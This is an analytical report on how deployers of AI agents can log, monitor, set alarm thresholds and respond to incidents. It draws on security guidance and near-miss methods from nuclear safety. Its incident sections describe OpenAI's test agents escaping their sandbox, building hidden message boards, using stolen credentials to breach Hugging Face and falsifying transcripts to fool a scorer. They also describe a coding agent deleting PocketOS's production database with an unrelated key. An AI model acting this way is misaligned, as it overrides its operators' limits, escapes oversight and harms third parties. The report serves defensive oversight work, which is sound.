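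ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) contains 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and rates the evidence behind each technique. A "feasible" rating, for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by rating. ATLAS is organised around what attackers do, so deployers have to work out which of their own logs would show each technique. In its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These techniques are a sensible place to start logging.

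| Guidance | Main things to log or watch | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Tool use, privilege changes, denied actions, internal processes | Expert judgement, with hypothetical scenarios |
| Megas and colleagues (NIST draft) | Requests, responses, separate AI traffic, unexpected file writes | Workshops and references to other frameworks |
| OWASP list | Agents' activity, goals and tool use | Expert review, with named examples for six of ten risks |
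| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, which the deployer matches to its logs | Case studies and a rating of the evidence for each technique |

OWASP and MITRE therefore cite the most evidence, but it shows only that attacks are possible or have happened. It doesn't show whether a particular log entry tends to appear before an attack succeeds, or how often the same entry appears when nothing is wrong. On both questions, all four sources rely mainly on expert judgement.

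The broad agreement among these sources is also weaker support than it seems, because the same specialists contribute to several of them and some sources cite others. MITRE staff helped write the NIST draft, which cites both ATLAS and OWASP. A NIST researcher sits on OWASP's review board, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to OWASP and ATLAS for lists of threats.

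A deployer can still use the guidance to decide what to log, since an investigation may need the logs even if they give no early warning. To connect the three signs in the refund example, the retailer needs the time and run number of every event, the person and agent involved, each tool call and its result (including refusals), every network destination, and the filter's verdict. It should also log the filter's version and threshold. Megas and colleagues list detection thresholds among the new things to log, and without them the retailer can't interpret a change in the number of injections it detects.

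### Does a rise in blocked attempts mean more risk?

Blocked attempts are easy to count, and a rising total looks like a warning. The main objection is that the total may rise because attackers have become more interested or because the filter has improved, even if the chance of a breach is no higher. In this invented example, attackers send the refund agent the same number of hostile messages every month:

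| Month | Sent | Caught by the filter | Reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| February, with a better filter | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| March, after attackers change their wording | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

In February, the number of blocked messages rises by half while the number that reach the agent falls by three-quarters. In March, seven times as many hostile messages get through, although the two-thirds drop in blocked messages could be mistaken for an improvement.

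Defenders of these measures reply that rates, novelty and partial successes are more informative than totals. A rate, such as blocked messages per 1,000 customer emails, corrects for a busy month. It doesn't correct for a change in the filter, so the retailer also needs to test the filter regularly on a fixed set of hostile messages. Suppose the filter blocks 600 messages in January and 900 in February, but catches 60% of the test set in January and 90% in February. The retailer can then estimate that attackers sent 1,000 messages each month (600 / 0.6 and 900 / 0.9), so their interest has not changed.

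That correction fails in March because the test messages still use the old wording. The filter still catches 90% of them, so the retailer would estimate that attackers had sent only about 333 messages. It may help to consider whether a signal is new. A single refusal from a tool the agent had never tried before deserves more attention than the hundredth refusal from a tool with a known fault.

Partial successes are attempts that get past one control before another stops them. If the agent obeys 1% of the hostile messages that reach it, and the access rules refuse the resulting calls, the retailer would see about four such refusals in January, one in February and seven in March. Unlike the blocked total, these refusals rise and fall with the number of hostile messages that reach the agent. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so the security team should read each case rather than wait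 for a trend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend prioritizing cases where a safeguard was triggered or a human reviewer denied an action.

Historical evidence gives some indirect support for monitoring attacks that partly succeed. Liu and colleagues used blacklists that recorded hostile traffic coming from an organisation's own addresses, which suggests that attackers already controlled some of its machines. Breach victims tended to have longer spells of high activity, which they interpret as slow clean-up. Victims also had more blacklisted addresses, so totals can be informative when they count partial successes rather than blocked attempts.

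*Time Series Forecasting of Cyber Attack Intensity* describes a method that uses the number of publicly reported attacks per day to forecast how intense future attacks will be. Such a forecast could help a security team plan its staffing, but it doesn't show whether a particular company's controls will work. The retailer would learn more about its own controls from how long it leaves known problems open, such as the number of days an unneeded permission stays in place after someone reports it.

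## What did recorded incidents and near misses show beforehand?

Security guidance on what to log rests mainly on expert judgement. Incident records provide a partial check on that guidance because they show which signs appeared before a real failure and how people responded. The important facts in each case are the earliest recorded sign, who could see it, when anyone acted, and how much time passed between the sign and the action.

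### A test that reached another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented because both companies published timelines and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' traces.

This was a laboratory evaluation, not a customer deployment. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the harness and instructions that OpenAI supplies to customers could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to under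 1% of its earlier level. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure, but it is more useful as a record of how early signs get lost inside an organisation.

For Hugging Face, the failure began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from one of its production servers. The table counts back from that date. The "package store" is an internal service that OpenAI's agents could fetch software from.

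| Date | Sign | Recorded response | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package store | None | 82 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there, asking other agents for a missing file | None | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team notices disallowed internet access, and use of the notes, at about this time | 46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | 14 |
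| 5 July | An alert follows a crash of the store | Responders find that agents have taken control of the store, shut it down and revoke their access | 6 |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses fail | None | 5 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None | 3 |

The earliest sign, a single stray file, came 82 days ahead, but it would have meant little to anyone who found it. The first sign that people are known to have noticed came around 26 May. OpenAI first acted to contain the agents about 40 days later, on 5 July.

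OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It made that judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't say how many similar alerts proved harmless. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and probe, so on-call staff had some reason to treat a scan as normal. But by 27 June, the staff also knew that the agents were using the package store to communicate and to move through the network.

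### What OpenAI did with its alerts

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff dealt with the flaw but missed the agents' behaviour. They rebuilt the package store, blocked the route the agents had used and removed a password that many test runs had shared. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had come across it again in June.

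Testing resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents soon rebuilt their message board by a completely different method. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses were an earlier hint, and OpenAI had 35 hours to notice them before an attempt succeeded.

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the breach at Hugging Face began. It concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems, and came 2 hours 40 minutes before the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43. Some of those secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders only began to stop the test runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert.

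OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI makes that claim already knowing what the agents did, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The alert of 27 June gave its staff much more notice, at two weeks.

### What the agents' work showed

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

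Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. That was about two and a half days before Hugging Face first lost data, so simply counting agents' writes to the package store could have raised an alarm in time. But nobody has published the store's normal traffic, so it is unknown how often such a count would raise false alarms.

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the alerts or the events in May, so the early part of the timeline relies on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they report no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit that METR (2026) values at about $400,000.

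For other organisations, the most useful warning sign may be impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might have no solution. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

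This comparison includes the tasks that caused no trouble, so it is better evidence than a pattern found by looking only at failures. It doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks take longer.

The events of May follow the same pattern. On 8 May, a training task required files on the internet that the agent had no permission to reach, and the agent tried to break out through the package store. The retailer's refund agent could also receive a request it has no permitted way to complete, such as a refund to a card that no longer exists. The retailer can count such requests and send them to a clerk before the agent looks for another way to complete them.

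OpenAI's later review of training records found that, during one training run, the research model increasingly probed parts of its environment that its tasks did not call for, and that training sometimes rewarded this. Only the supplier can watch for this warning sign. At the time, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding work.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had much less warning. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's reconstruction, covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze summarises it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

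| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data and cleaning up |

Much of the first day's activity took place on other companies' systems, so Hugging Face could reconstruct it only later. The number of actions then fell by 70% on the day before the main attack. Even someone who saw all the agents' activity could have taken this drop as a sign that the danger was passing.

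Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the attack's discovery to a system in which language models sort through security data and link related signals. But noze reports that several layers of monitoring had produced signals during the attack without anything escalating them to the right level. The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, 46 hours after the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

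A much older weakness was a shared account that had full administrator rights over several groups of servers because of a set-up error. The error was years old, according to noze. A list of accounts with administrator rights would have revealed it at any time.

A debrief from SANS, a security training organisation, almost certainly concerns the same breach. It doesn't name the company, but it describes a publicly disclosed incident involving an autonomous agent in July 2026 and refers readers to a post-mortem on the Cloud Security Alliance's site. The matching document there is the Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). SANS's figure of about 20,000 commands is also close to Hugging Face's 17,600 actions.

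Another SANS figure, four days from the first reconnaissance to the full attack, fits Hugging Face's timeline less well. In that timeline, the attack peaked on the third day and the whole intrusion lasted four and a half days. SANS calls its incident figures approximate. A security team that planned on four days' notice would be overestimating its warning time, especially because Hugging Face could not see some of the early activity.

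SANS reports that the alerts arrived over a weekend at the wrong severity and nobody on call was paged. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. At OpenAI, the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. If alerts were spread evenly over the week, all three would fall on a weekend only about 2% of the time. This pattern was noticed afterwards in very few cases, and OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing, but any organisation can check its own weekend response times.

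SANS also expects decoy credentials would have caught the agents within an hour, because software that tries everything will try the decoys too. Hugging Face's team agreed that it should have had decoys, but nobody has tested the one-hour figure. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem lists behaviour typical of an AI attacker, such as repeating actions and running many at once. These signs help responders recognise an attack that has already begun.

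### A deletion that took nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The backups were stored with the volume, so they were deleted too. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds, which left almost no time to react.

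Later commentary has claimed that indicators were visible beforehand, which is fair for the standing weaknesses. The key could delete live data, and the backups would not survive the loss of the volume they protected. A review of either would have shown the danger. But Crane says PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains and did not know what else it could do, so only someone who thought to test the key would have seen its weakness.

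The claim is much weaker as a description of early warning, because the credential problem and the search for another key occurred during the run, when a person would have had little chance to step in. Software that held every deletion for approval could have stopped the deletion.

| Case | Earliest sign that someone could have acted on | Who could see it | First containment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
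| OpenAI's tests | Disallowed internet access, about 26 May | An internal team | 5 July | 40 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Alerts over the weekend of 11 July | Its security team | 13 July | Up to two days |
| PocketOS | A key that could delete live data | PocketOS and Railway | After the deletion | As long as the key had existed |

Cyera, a data-security vendor, has counted 188 cases of damage by AI agents. The count suggests that the PocketOS incident was not isolated, but it leaves out agents that had equally powerful keys and did no harm, so it can't be used to estimate how risky such a key is.

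### Do near misses predict serious incidents?

The idea that small events warn of large ones goes back at least to 1931. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every serious injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Many people running safety programmes took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

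Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. They also argue that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones, so a company can reduce cuts and falls without making an explosion less likely. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had its lowest injury rate in the year before its explosion.

A near miss is more informative when it follows the same path as the serious event. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A misleading water level led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was running close to full power. The operators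 there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

OpenAI's agents were also involved in smaller incidents before the July breach. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file searched for it on Hugging Face with a user's access token, which someone had accidentally left on the public internet. On 26 May, other agents used more of these tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July breach. But in both May incidents, agents that could not finish a task used other people's credentials on Hugging Face, and agents did the same on a far larger scale 46 days after the second incident. A team looking for shared paths would have treated the May incidents as serious even though they did little harm.

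### How the nuclear regulator weighs a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has assessed such events since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It rates each event by the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The records also include Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put the chance of core damage there at about six in 1,000.

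The rule for calculating the weight is what makes the method useful elsewhere. Analysts treat every safeguard that failed as failed. A safeguard that worked gets no credit for having worked on the day, and they assume it could have failed at its usual rate. If the remaining safeguards fail independently of one another, the weight of an event is

P(harm | event) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that one remaining safeguard fails. For a weakness that lasts for some time, such as a broken pump, analysts instead estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

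The same rule works for a stopped agent action. Suppose the refund agent writes an email containing a stranger's order history, and the mail filter blocks it. If the filter misses 10% of the planted emails in its weekly test, the event has a weight of 0.10. Now suppose the agent only tries to open a stranger's record and the access rules refuse. For harm to follow, the access rules would have to fail (one time in 1,000), the agent would have to put the data in an email (half the time), and the filter would have to miss it (10%). The weight is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.00005. (All these probabilities are invented.)

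| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks an email with a stranger's data | 0.10 |
| The access rules refuse to open a stranger's record | 0.00005 |
| The filter is switched off for three days | 0.11 |

One blocked email therefore weighs as much as 2,000 refused lookups. A chart that counted both as "blocked actions" would bury the email.

The last row is a weakness rather than an attempted action. It uses the earlier example in which the redesigned refund form led the agent to pick the wrong customer about once every 22 days. If each such error produces an email that only the filter can stop, the chance that at least one email gets out over three days is about 12.6% with the filter off and 1.3% with it on, a difference of 11 percentage points. Those three days deserve as much attention as the blocked email, even if nothing happened during them.

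The retailer can add up the weights each month to see whether its total exposure is rising. It should also multiply each weight by the size of the possible harm, because a leak of 10,000 order histories is worse than a leak of one.

These numbers are much less certain than the nuclear ones. The NRC has decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while the retailer would have to guess some of its probabilities and revise them whenever it changed models. Multiplying the probabilities also understates the risk if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. Before July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared a password for the package store, so they were less separate than they looked. OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

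The NRC's method has not shown that near misses forecast accidents either, because core damage is too rare to compare forecasts with results. The method is a disciplined way to decide which events deserve an investigation. Applying it to the alert of 27 June would have directed attention to the safeguards that still separated the agents from the outside world. The agents had already reached the internet in May, so the limits on their network access should have counted for little.

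### Overrides and corrections

Every time a person stops or corrects an agent, the organisation gets evidence of a near miss. A clerk may reverse a refund decision, a manager may refuse to approve a payment, or an engineer may interrupt a coding agent before it deletes a folder. For each one, the organisation should record what the agent was about to do, what the person did instead, and whether anything else would have stopped it. If nothing else would have, the person was the last safeguard, and the seriousness of the near miss depends on how often people in that position miss such errors.

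The number of overrides means little without the number of cases people reviewed. In this invented example, the count falls while the agent gets worse:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that clerks reviewed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Overrides | 20 | 12 |
| Override rate | 2% | 3% |
| Share of planted errors that clerks caught | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated error rate | 2.5% | 6% |

The last two rows correct for errors that tired or overly trusting clerks miss. The retailer adds some deliberately wrong decisions to the clerks' queue, measures the share they catch, and divides the override rate by that share. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that the clerks don't overrule correct decisions. The retailer must also block the planted decisions from reaching customers.

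People may correct an agent more often when it gets worse, just as interruptions rose in the Claude Code logs. Interruptions usually follow the agent's mistakes, but they can come before an incident because the person stops the mistake before it does harm.

Decisions not to intervene belong in the same record. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an unusual event, found its immediate cause and let the run continue. If a team records why it didn't intervene and what would change its mind, the next person to see a related sign can connect it to the earlier event.

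### Who has to report a near miss?

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that US pilots, air traffic controllers and others use to report mistakes and close calls that did no harm. No comparable system for AI is in wide use. Public collections of AI incidents depend largely on news reports and on what companies choose to disclose, so they miss most events that someone stopped in time.

The July breach of Hugging Face suggests what a shared system might collect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said publicly only in the weeks after the breach that their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in such incidents, read full transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to search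 training data for similar events, which would show how often the behaviour had occurred without causing an incident.

Two US states require reports of some AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly requires actual harm. It covers a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

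One part of the definition does cover precursors to harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Whether the July breach would meet the definition is debatable. It injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, but the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. ExploitGym tests hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. The alert of 27 June would have been even harder to fit into the definition. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic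 risk from using models internally. These summaries could mention such an alert, but the law doesn't require them to list near misses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 covered more precursors, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if they gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced that wording with a definition close to California's, so New York will mainly get faster reports of the same kinds of event.

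Both laws apply to the companies that develop frontier models. They don't require a retailer that rents a model to report a blocked email or a clerk's override, and the retailer has no right to be told about its supplier's near misses unless its contract provides one.

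## Where should alarm thresholds be set, and what should an alarm trigger?

A retailer with no right to hear about its supplier's near misses has to rely mostly on its own alarms. It must choose each alarm's threshold and response together, because a threshold that is fine for logging an event may be crossed far too easily to justify shutting the agent down.

### Rare failures, many false alarms

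Suppose the refund agent now handles 10,000 runs a day, of which 50 (0.5%) fail and 9,950 are healthy. (The agent's figures here and below are invented.) The retailer can choose a looser or stricter threshold for its monitor. A clerk needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alarms a day | 35 | 20 |
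| False alarms a day | About 498 | About 100 |
| Precision | 6.6% | 17% |
| Review time a day | 44 hours | 10 hours |
| Failures missed a day | 15 | 30 |

At the looser threshold, checking alarms would take more than five full-time clerks, and about 14 of every 15 alarms would be false. Precision was similarly low in practice for the sepsis alert in the two emergency departments, where 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

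Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 413 alarms a day, of which only 15 (3.6%) are real. Clerks would spend over two hours on these alarms for each extra failure they found.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking a run is worthwhile when

chance of failure > cost of checking / loss that checking would avert

If a clerk costs $30 an hour, a five-minute check costs $2.50. If catching a failed refund saves $50 on average, the check breaks even when the chance that the refund has failed is 5% ($2.50 / $50).

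The stricter threshold gains the retailer $701 a day, compared with $419 for the looser one. The looser threshold catches 35 failures, which saves $1,750, but the checks cost about $1,331. Its overall precision of 6.6% is above the break-even chance, but the 413 extra alarms it raises have only a 3.6% chance of being real, which is below it. The retailer should therefore apply the break-even rule to the least suspicious runs that would still raise an alarm, not to the average alarm. If each catch saved $100, the break-even chance would drop to 2.5%, and the looser threshold would be the better choice, with a gain of $2,169 a day compared with $1,701.

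The rule uses the loss that checking would prevent, which may be much less than the total loss. If the alarm sounds after the customer has read the wrong email, a clerk might save only $20 of the $50, and the break-even chance rises to 12.5%. If a misdirected email would cost the company $5,000 and there is still time to stop it, the break-even chance is 0.05%, so a clerk should check even if the chance that the email is misdirected is only one in 2,000.

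A monitor's score is rarely a probability, so the retailer has to convert it to one. If eight of the last 200 runs with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 failed, a new run in that range has about a 4% chance of failing.

### Tired reviewers

The figures so far hold only if clerks recognise every real failure they check. Alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones, can cancel the benefit of higher recall. Suppose clerks recognise 90% of real failures when they check 120 alarms a day but only 50% when they check 533. They would catch 18 failures a day at the stricter threshold and between 17 and 18 at the looser one, while checking more than four times as many alarms.

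Few studies have directly measured alert fatigue among people who oversee AI agents. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite research in which human overseers missed wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Their paper proposes a framework for oversight but doesn't test how overseers' performance changes with the number of alarms.

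The retailer can measure this itself by hiding known failures among the alarms, as it did with planted errors in the clerks' review queue. If clerks catch fewer planted failures in weeks with more alarms, the retailer should set the threshold to trigger fewer alarms or hire more reviewers.

### A threshold taken from healthy runs

Once the retailer knows how many false alarms its clerks can handle, it can set the threshold to produce about that many. If the limit is 100 a day, or 1% of healthy runs, the retailer can take 999 recent runs that the payment ledger confirms as healthy, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of these scores. A new healthy run that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

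This method is called split-conformal calibration. For n healthy runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the lowest. Here that is position 990. Huang and colleagues used this method to set PrefixGuard's threshold, with a target of 10%. They reserved a tenth of their runs for it, because a monitor can be unusually good at recognising runs from its own training data.

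The retailer has to set the threshold using the highest score in each run because a high score at any step sets off the alarm. If it chose a threshold that 1% of healthy steps exceed, a healthy run of 20 steps would have about an 18% chance of a false alarm, assuming the steps are independent.

The target holds only on average across samples of healthy runs. With a single sample of 999 runs, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or 48 to 170 false alarms a day. With 99 runs, the threshold is the highest score, and the true rate has a 5% chance of being about 3% or more.

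The sample also has to be free of failures. In 999 unchecked runs, about five would be failures. If all five had very high scores, the tenth-highest score overall would be only the fifth-highest among the healthy runs. The false-alarm rate would then be about 0.5%, and the monitor would miss more failures than the retailer intended.

The assumption most likely to fail is that future healthy runs will resemble past ones. A new model, tool or refund policy can make it false overnight. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave about 20% on new cases. The retailer should reset the threshold after any major change and compare each day's false alarms with the expected 100. If total alarms jump to 300, the clerks' checks will show whether more runs are failing or healthy runs now look different.

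### Adding up small changes

A threshold on single runs can miss a slow change that spreads across many runs. A fixed limit on a daily measure can also miss it if each day's value stays just under the limit. A cumulative sum catches such changes by adding up how far each day's value exceeds the normal level. Dubey used the same kind of running total within a single run.

Suppose the access rules normally deny 2.0% of the refund agent's tool calls. The retailer allows 0.5 percentage points for ordinary variation and sets the alarm at a total of 3.0. If x(t) is the percentage denied on day t, then

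S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 2.0 − 0.5)

| Day | Calls denied | Excess over 2.5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The alarm sounds on day four. A fixed limit of 4% would never have sounded, because no single day reached it.

The allowance determines which changes the method can catch. A steady rise to 3.0% adds 0.5 a day and triggers the alarm on day six, but a steady rise to 2.5% adds nothing. A common choice is half the smallest change worth catching, and that change is one percentage point here. A fixed limit is still useful alongside the cumulative sum because it would trigger an alarm first if the rate reached 4.5% for one day, which would add only 2.0 to the total.

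The right settings also depend on volume. With 10,000 calls a day, chance moves the daily percentage by about 0.14 points, so it would almost never trigger an alarm at these settings. With 100 calls a day, it would trigger one about every three weeks. A real rise can also have an innocent cause, so this alarm is a reason to read some of the denied calls.

### Five responses to an alarm

| Response | What happens | Lead time needed | Cost of a false alarm |
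|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Software records the sign for later | None | Almost nothing |
| Sample for review | Clerks read some of the flagged runs | Days | A few minutes for each run they read |
| Require approval | Software holds the action until a clerk agrees | Seconds | A clerk's time and a delay for one customer |
| Reduce permissions | The agent can no longer pay refunds over $100, for example | Seconds if automatic, minutes to hours if not | Staff take over the larger refunds |
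| Pause | The agent stops and staff take every case | Seconds if automatic, minutes to hours if not | A delay for every customer |

Logging suits weak signs, such as a single denied call, which may matter only in combination with others. Reviewing a sample suits drift and other changes that take days to do serious harm. Requiring approval suits signs that appear shortly before the harm, because software can hold an email until a clerk has read it. The retailer needs enough clerks to keep up, though. If checking the held emails takes 44 hours of work a day and the retailer has two clerks, the queue will grow every day.

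The same cost rule applies to the stronger responses. At 10,000 runs a day, pausing the agent for an hour moves about 417 cases to staff, which costs about $1,040 at $2.50 each. If the pause would prevent a theft of customer records that would cost the company $500,000, it is worthwhile once the chance of a theft exceeds about 0.2%. The retailer should therefore let software pause the agent on fairly weak evidence of an intruder.

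A suspected drop in accuracy from 95% to 83% needs a different response. If real, the drop would add about 50 wrong refunds an hour, at a cost of $2,500, so pausing for an hour makes sense only if the chance that the drop is real exceeds about 42%. Five clerks could first check 50 recent decisions in under an hour, for $125.

The US government recommends settling such choices in advance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends a written policy that pairs defined scenarios with intended responses, software that enforces the policy automatically, and a severity score for incidents and near misses. It also recommends that an organisation verify and strengthen its containment before restarting an agent. The guidance is voluntary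 and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

### What CISA and the FBI recommend

The newest US guidance concerns attackers who use AI agents. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software kits that use AI agents to automate stages of a break-in. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving these kits at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It has found that the kits exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets.

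CISA wants organisations to name the people who may contain an attack and to approve and test containment actions beforehand, so that nobody has to wait for permission during an incident (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). It also recommends giving every account only the permissions it needs and keeping logs on a separate system protected from tampering.

CISA recommends watching for bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. According to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), attackers who use these kits give up stealth for speed. Their activity may therefore be easier to notice, but defenders have less time to act on it.

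The FBI gives similar advice in its Countershift programme, which its director publicised a day after CISA's alert (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). *Countershift 01* recommends deciding in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. It cites security firms' figures showing that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached, and that they stole data within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of intrusions.

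By that standard, a review queue that takes all day to clear is too slow to stop an intruder. Having staff on call may not be enough either. OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours after the 19 July alert to begin stopping the test runs.

The FBI also suggests a small test that most organisations could run within a week. The organisation chooses one essential service and two existing protections, such as a limit on repeated requests and the ability to end a user's session. It triggers each protection and then repeats an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, to confirm that the service still works. The retailer could run a similar test by pausing the refund agent and timing how long the last tool call takes to stop and how long staff take to pick up the waiting cases.

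The advice from CISA and the FBI draws on real incidents, but neither agency cites a comparison showing that organisations with preapproved responses suffer less harm. The main argument for preapproval is that recent attacks have left very little time to get approval.

### How many organisations can stop an agent quickly?

Several surveys have covered how quickly organizations can detect and contain out-of-scope actions by AI agents, but companies that sell security products paid for all of them. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security. About a third of respondents could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Another 8% would find the problem only at a scheduled review, according to SecurityInfoWatch's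 *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

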